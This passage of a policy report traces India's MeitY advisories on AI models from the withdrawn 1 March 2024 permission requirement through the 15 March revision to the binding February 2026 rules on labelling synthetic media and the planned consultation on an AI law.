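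A company that decided it needed permission would not have known how to get it. The Fifth Elephant's members asked which government body they should approach and how to apply. Communications Today reported that Jameela Sahiba of The Dialogue, a policy research group, raised the lack of timelines. Applicants might have had to give a demonstration or undergo a stress test, according to Mondaq's *Navigating MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models*, but the letter mentioned neither.

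The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's letter included Chatterjee's phone number and email address, and officials could have worked out a procedure later, but the ministry wanted compliance "with immediate effect". With no time limit for its decisions, it could have kept a product off the market by not answering. The clause also covered the "use" and "availability" of a model, not only its launch. Read literally, it required permission for chatbots that millions of Indians were already using, and their owners would have had to withdraw them until the government replied.

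### Competition and political speech

Startups argued that large companies could afford extra testing and the approval process, while small ones could not. The Fifth Elephant's members feared this would create a "Big Tech monopoly". Chandrasekhar's exemption answered this objection well, at least if companies could rely on it, because it put the burden on the large firms.

But the exemption made the rule harder to justify as a safety measure, because a small company's chatbot can give false answers just as a large company's can. The Internet Governance Project argues that singling out platforms by size does not reduce the harms from AI and could hinder competition. It also argues that requiring permission would let the government control how the largest companies develop and deploy AI in India.

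Advocates Ravi Singh Chhikara and Vaishali Chauhan develop this concern in The Quint's *Is the Govt's AI Advisory an Attempt To Manipulate Information*. They argue that the government could approve models whose answers favoured it and hold back others, which could give the ruling party an advantage in the approaching election. They also fear that the government could dictate the wording of the warnings shown to users, though the letter did not prescribe any.

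The ministers replied that they were protecting the election. Vaishnaw said testing was necessary for the safety of citizens and the democratic process, and a convincing deepfake released just before a vote can do damage that a later correction cannot repair. But this is mainly a reason to label synthetic media and remove deepfakes quickly, and the ministry had already asked for both. Requiring permission would instead have meant officials judging a model before anyone had used it to break the law.

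There is no evidence that the government refused permission to any model, for political reasons or otherwise. The advocates were concerned about what the clause would have allowed. The letter set no criteria for a decision, did not require officials to give reasons and offered no appeal. It also followed a minister's complaint about a chatbot's description of the prime minister, so companies could easily conclude that such answers would count against them.

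A company could have responded by making its chatbot refuse political questions, without any official asking it to. Waghre says in Scroll that statements like Chandrasekhar's leave all intermediaries operating "under ambiguity". Anil Bandhakavi of Logically, a company that works against misinformation, warns in Scroll that standardised answers to politically sensitive questions could make chatbots less able to give nuanced answers.

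### A farming chatbot as an example

A startup with ten employees might offer farmers a chatbot for questions about pests, fertiliser and weather. It might pay a large American company for access to a language model rather than train its own.

Under the text of 1 March alone, the startup would probably have to assume that the letter covered it, because even if it was not an intermediary, it could be a "platform". Its chatbot would sometimes recommend the wrong pesticide, so the model was arguably "unreliable". The startup would need permission and a label warning of possible errors. It would also have to ensure that the chatbot did not permit "any bias", although a model trained mostly on English text might well give worse answers in Marathi than in English. If it counted as an intermediary, it would have 15 days to send the ministry a status report.

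The permission clause did not specify who had to apply. The American company made the model available in India and the startup used it, so the ministry could have expected an application from either or both. The clause also did not specify whether the startup would have to apply again each time its supplier updated the model. The startup had ten employees and no procedure to follow, so its safest course would have been to take the chatbot offline and write to Chatterjee.

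The startup's position was much better after 4 March. Chandrasekhar had exempted it from seeking permission because it was a startup, and Vaishnaw had exempted it from the whole advisory because it worked in agriculture. Chandrasekhar still recommended labels and consent, which would cost little.

Two problems would remain. Vaishnaw also said the advisory applied to models on social media platforms, according to LatestLY's *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens safety*. If farmers reached the chatbot through WhatsApp, his remarks could be read as both exempting the chatbot and covering it. The American supplier was a large company and might still need permission for its newest model. If it held that model back from India, the startup could not offer it to farmers, despite its own exemption.

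A farmer who lost a crop after following the chatbot's advice could sue the startup under ordinary law, regardless of either minister's statement and whether or not the startup had government permission for the chatbot.

### Whether anyone complied

No public record shows that a company applied for permission under the 1 March advisory or filed the status report. BTG Advaya had said the report "may be a non-starter" because it was unclear how the ministry would manage or enforce reporting in a market of India's size. The Fifth Elephant's members did not know whether companies had to report if they had not received the letter directly.

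The ministry may have expected replies from only a few companies. Inc42's *IT ministry removes approval need for new AI models rollout* reports that the ministry sent the replacement advisory of 15 March to eight large platforms, including Facebook, WhatsApp, Google and Microsoft, but not to the Indian AI companies Sarvam AI and Krutrim. If it used the same list on 1 March, most of the startups that objected never received the original advisory.

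The lack of a public record is only weak evidence that nobody complied, since companies would have sent their reports privately. But they also had little reason to report early, because the reports weren't due until 16 March and the ministry dropped the requirement the day before.

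## The advisory of 15 March 2024 and what became of its demands

### What changed in the text

The 15 March advisory replaced the 1 March advisory entirely but left the December 2023 advisory unchanged, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). The nine earlier directions on deepfakes therefore still applied to platforms, along with whatever the ministry kept from 1 March. Lexplosion sets out the new advisory clause by clause, while JSA's paper and AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) compare its wording with the old one.

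| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for under-testing or unreliable models | Companies must get it from the government | No such demand |
| Status report | Due within 15 days | No such demand |
| Unlawful content | Content that breaks Rule 3(1)(b) or the IT Act | The same, plus content that breaks any other law in force |
| Bias and elections | Computer systems must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten elections | Unchanged |
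| Label on unreliable models | Companies must warn that the output may be wrong | Unchanged |
| Consent popup | Optional | Optional, and an "equivalent mechanism" will do |
| Notice to users about penalties | Companies must give it | Unchanged |
| Synthetic content | A label or permanent metadata showing where the material came from | The same, plus a way to identify any user or system that alters the material |
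| Timing | Immediate compliance | Immediate compliance |

AZB & Partners calls the wider clause on unlawful content "expansive to say the least". The clause probably changed little for user posts, because the last of the eleven classes in Rule 3(1)(b) already covered anything that violates a law in force.

JSA points out that a consent popup normally asks users to agree to something, whereas the ministry only wanted companies to inform users. The new words "or equivalent mechanism" presumably allowed a company to put a line of text under the chat window instead. JSA also complains that the ministry still had not explained "unreliable" or "under-tested". This vagueness now mattered less, because a company that misjudged its own model would have left out a warning, whereas under the first letter it would have launched a product without permission.

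The ministry again sent the new letter to all intermediaries and platforms, and left out the exemptions that Chandrasekhar and Vaishnaw had announced on 4 March. Formally, a farming startup with a chatbot was covered once more. The startup had to label its chatbot as fallible and keep it free of "any bias", but no longer needed permission to offer it.

### Who received it, and why the ministry changed course

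According to Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight*, the letter reportedly went to eight companies and services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google/YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and the Indian social media company ShareChat. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is not on the list. Most of the recipients host large amounts of user content, and the list looks more like the ministry's usual correspondents on deepfakes than a selection of companies testing AI models.

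The ministry said the new advisory superseded the old one, but published accounts quote no official reason for the change. The Carnegie Endowment links the change to the sharp criticism of the first letter, AZB & Partners presumes that industry concerns prompted it, and JSA mentions the ambiguities in the text. No fuller explanation from Chandrasekhar or the ministry has surfaced since.

*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) praises the reversal as evidence of the "nimbleness and agility" of the government's approach. But the ministry could reverse course in two weeks because an advisory has no procedure to slow it down, which is also why it could demand permission without consulting anyone.

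### Whether the advisory still stands

The ministry does not appear to have withdrawn the advisory of 15 March. Accounts that describe the advisory as withdrawn refer to the letter of 1 March. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), last updated on 1 July 2026, still lists the 15 March advisory among MeitY's advisories. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology adopted Guidelines on due diligence* gives its status as "adopted" and records no later event. According to Mondaq's *New MeitY advisory seeks prompt removal of prohibited content from platforms*, the ministry described a later advisory on removing prohibited content as a continuation of its letters of 26 December 2023 and 15 March 2024.

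AZB & Partners concluded in 2024 that the advisory was not legally binding. According to a later commentary on Mondaq, MeitY's advisories on generative AI lacked statutory force and "were not enforced thoroughly".

The draft amendments of 2026 could change this for future advisories by making compliance with them part of due diligence. The ministry published the amendments on 30 March, revised them on 21 April and took comments until 7 May. They were still a draft on 1 July. The ministry called them "clarificatory and procedural", but ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) reports that platforms had until then been able to contest an advisory, or delay acting on it, without a clearly defined statutory consequence.

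SFLC.in, an Indian digital rights group, cites the AI advisory in its *Initial Statement* on the draft as an example of a letter that would be binding if the ministry issued it after the amendments took effect. On that reading, the letter of 15 March 2024 would become binding only if the ministry sent it again and stated its legal basis. The ministry could find a basis fairly easily for the clause on deepfakes, but would struggle to find one for the clause on bias, a subject neither the Act nor the rules mention.

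### Labels and metadata become a rule

The ministry turned only the demands on synthetic media into binding law. Chandrasekhar had said in January 2024 that the government might amend the IT Rules to cover AI if the Digital India Act took too long, according to press coverage that AZB & Partners cites. MeitY published a draft amendment with an explanatory note on 22 October 2025, notified the final version on 10 February 2026 and brought it into force on 20 February.

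Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026) notes that this time the ministry used the government's rule-making powers under the IT Act. A platform that ignores the amendment therefore directly breaches its due diligence obligations, without any need to argue over whether a letter is binding. The drafting was still hurried in places. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), published six days after the rules took effect, corrected two passages that cited India's code of criminal procedure without its penal code.

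The amendment defines "synthetically generated information" as audio, visual or audio-visual material, created or altered artificially or algorithmically, that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way viewers are likely to mistake for the real thing. Raghuvanshi's *Rules to regulate AI generated content notified* lists exclusions for routine editing, accessibility tools, academic use and technical corrections made in good faith.

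The binding rule's definition does not include text, so the rule is narrower than the advisory, which had asked for labels on synthetic "text, audio, visual or audio-visual information". The rule would not have required a label on Gemini's written answer about Modi.

Two groups have the heaviest duties. Under the new Rule 3(3), an intermediary that offers tools for making or spreading synthetic material must take reasonable technical measures to stop users from producing unlawful material with them. It must also prominently label lawful synthetic material and embed metadata or another identifier that points to the system that made it. Under Rule 4(1A), a significant social media intermediary must ask users before they post whether their material is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and clearly label the material if it turns out to be synthetic.

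The second of these duties settles a question the advisory left open. In 2024 AZB & Partners could not tell what the ministry expected of a platform that offered no AI tools but could not stop its users from uploading AI-made material. A large social network now has to ask users whether their uploads are AI-made and check their answers.

The ministry also shortened several deadlines, which it summarises in MeitY's explanation of the amendment:

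| Trigger | Earlier limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Court order or reasoned government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Individual's complaint about sexual images, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Most user complaints about content listed in Rule 3(1)(b) | 72 hours | 36 hours |

Platforms must remind users of the rules at least once every three months, as SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026) also reports. The old rules required a yearly notice, and in December 2023 the ministry wanted a reminder at every login.

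If a user made a realistic video of an election candidate taking a bribe and uploaded it to a large social network, the advisory meant that the company behind the video tool should have added either a label or metadata. The network had no clear duty to label videos it only hosted. Since February 2026, the toolmaker has had to try to block such a video if it is unlawful, and the network has had to ask the user whether the video is synthetic and check the answer. If the video is published anyway and the candidate complains of impersonation, the network has two hours to take it down.

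The advisory also called for metadata that could identify a user who altered the material, whereas the identifier in the new rule, as AZB & Partners summarises it, has to reveal the tool. A platform may still have to disclose information identifying a user who breaks the rules, but only where the law requires it, and it can use its account records to do so.

Section 79 protects some intermediaries only if they do not select or modify what they transmit, so a company that filtered posts might have worried about losing its safe harbour. In the amendment, the ministry clarified that removing material to comply with the rules, including with automated tools, does not breach that condition.

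The amendment has no equivalent of the advisory's label for unreliable models. A company must mark a realistic fake video as synthetic, but these rules do not require it to warn that its chatbot makes mistakes. The new duties also still apply only to intermediaries, and in July 2026 the government again left open whether chatbots count as such. If the owner of a stand-alone image generator is not an intermediary, Rule 3(3) does not bind it.

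Labels can also fail technically. AZB & Partners warned in 2024 that people could easily remove AI watermarks at the point of origin, and that platforms would then struggle to trace the material's source. The new rules prohibit platforms from letting anyone remove or suppress the labels, but platforms cannot control what happens to a file before it reaches them. In its 2026 draft amendments, the ministry also proposed that labels stay clearly visible for the whole duration of the content.

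### Bias and elections

The clause on bias and elections has had no comparable follow-up. Among the MeitY measures that AZB & Partners lists up to July 2026, the advisory is the only one in which the ministry tells platforms in general not to permit bias or threaten elections. There is no known case of the ministry acting against a company under this clause.

Government policy on bias has instead moved towards voluntary measures. A MeitY committee led by Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, wrote the main document, the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), for industry and regulators. The committee counts bias among the main risks of AI and wants developers to test their systems for fairness. It suggests that companies explore automated tools for detecting bias but proposes no penalty for those that don't.

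The committee also defined bias, which the ministry had failed to do in March 2024. Its definition was a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others". This is close to the X user's complaint that Gemini answered differently about Modi, Zelenskyy and Trump.

Industry regulators may go further. In June 2025 the securities regulator, SEBI, proposed that AI models used by market firms should not discriminate against any group of clients. This standard is easier to apply than the advisory's, because a regulator can compare how a firm treats its clients, while people disagree about what counts as an unbiased answer about a politician.

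The February 2026 amendment addresses only some of the risks to elections. It covers a fake video of a candidate like any other deepfake, and the two-hour limit matters most in the last days of a campaign. It does not cover a chatbot's written answer that gives voters the wrong polling date.

### Prior permission

The nearest thing to an official verdict on the permission clause is in MeitY's own *India AI Governance Guidelines*, published twenty months after the ministry introduced the clause. The guidelines advise regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy requirements" "unless deemed necessary", and give "mandatory approvals, licensing conditions" as examples. Several MeitY officials sat on the committee that drafted them, and S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, wrote the foreword.

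Sources disagree about when the government released the guidelines. AZB & Partners dates them to 5 November 2025, while a February 2026 government document on the PIB site describes them as "releasing in AI Impact Summit 2026". The earlier date must be right for the text, because the committee refers to the February 2026 summit as a future event.

The guidelines do not rule out requiring government permission for AI models. They are not binding, and the committee does not say who would decide that approvals were necessary or on what evidence. It tells regulators to prioritise real and present harm and to choose the least burdensome instrument that works. The demand of 1 March 2024 would have been hard to justify on either criterion, since it covered every "unreliable" model whatever its use, and the ministry kept a labelling requirement for the same models two weeks later.

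The committee also concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It preferred to enforce existing laws and amend them where they fell short. For example, it wanted the government to clarify how the IT Act's definition of an intermediary applies to systems that generate content. It thought the immunity in section 79 would not apply to many of these systems. Critics had made a similar argument against Chandrasekhar in 2024.

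Prior approval may have returned in another form. In 2026 MeitY sent WhatsApp notices about a new username feature, raising concerns about impersonation, phishing and scams in which criminals pose as police and pretend to arrest people online. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, writes that the episode raised questions about whether the ministry was using safe harbour "as a prelaunch product-approval mechanism". The feature was not an AI model and the notices did not require WhatsApp to seek permission, but a company that hears from the ministry about an unreleased feature has much the same reason to wait as one that received the letter of 1 March.

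### The consultation paper on an AI law

In December 2025 the government still preferred to rely on existing laws, according to Nadkarni. On 9 July 2026 Krishnan said the government would begin discussions with interested groups and start drafting AI regulation. He left the regulation's form and scope open.

On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he wanted it to focus on "safety related to AI use", called deepfakes a nuisance and said the country needed a "techno-legal solution", meaning technical safeguards combined with regulation. He also said industry would have to take the primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists skilling, inclusivity and a "human-first approach"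 among the other themes, and The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) adds harm to users.

On 23 October Vaishnaw went further, telling a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The Malayalam-language newspaper Mathrubhumi likewise reported on 24 October that the government would begin consulting on a law in the coming weeks. The move toward legislation was a clear departure from the guidelines of the previous November.

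The themes these outlets listed do not include government approval or compulsory testing before release. "Safety" could cover either, and Vaishnaw had defended the advisory in March 2024 as a request to test models before launching them. But his remarks about industry's responsibility suggest duties that companies would carry out themselves.

Other agencies had already responded to more capable models in 2026 by addressing the organisations that might be attacked, without asking for control over the models' release. On 5 May SEBI warned market firms about AI tools that find security flaws in software, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and told them to strengthen their defences. On 25 May CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, advised organisations to patch critical flaws within hours.

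The month Vaishnaw had given for the consultation paper ended in early November without its release. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, amid global concerns about AI and encryption. The ministry may be reconsidering how the paper should treat the most capable models, which could bring testing or approval back into the discussion, or it may just need more time to update the text.
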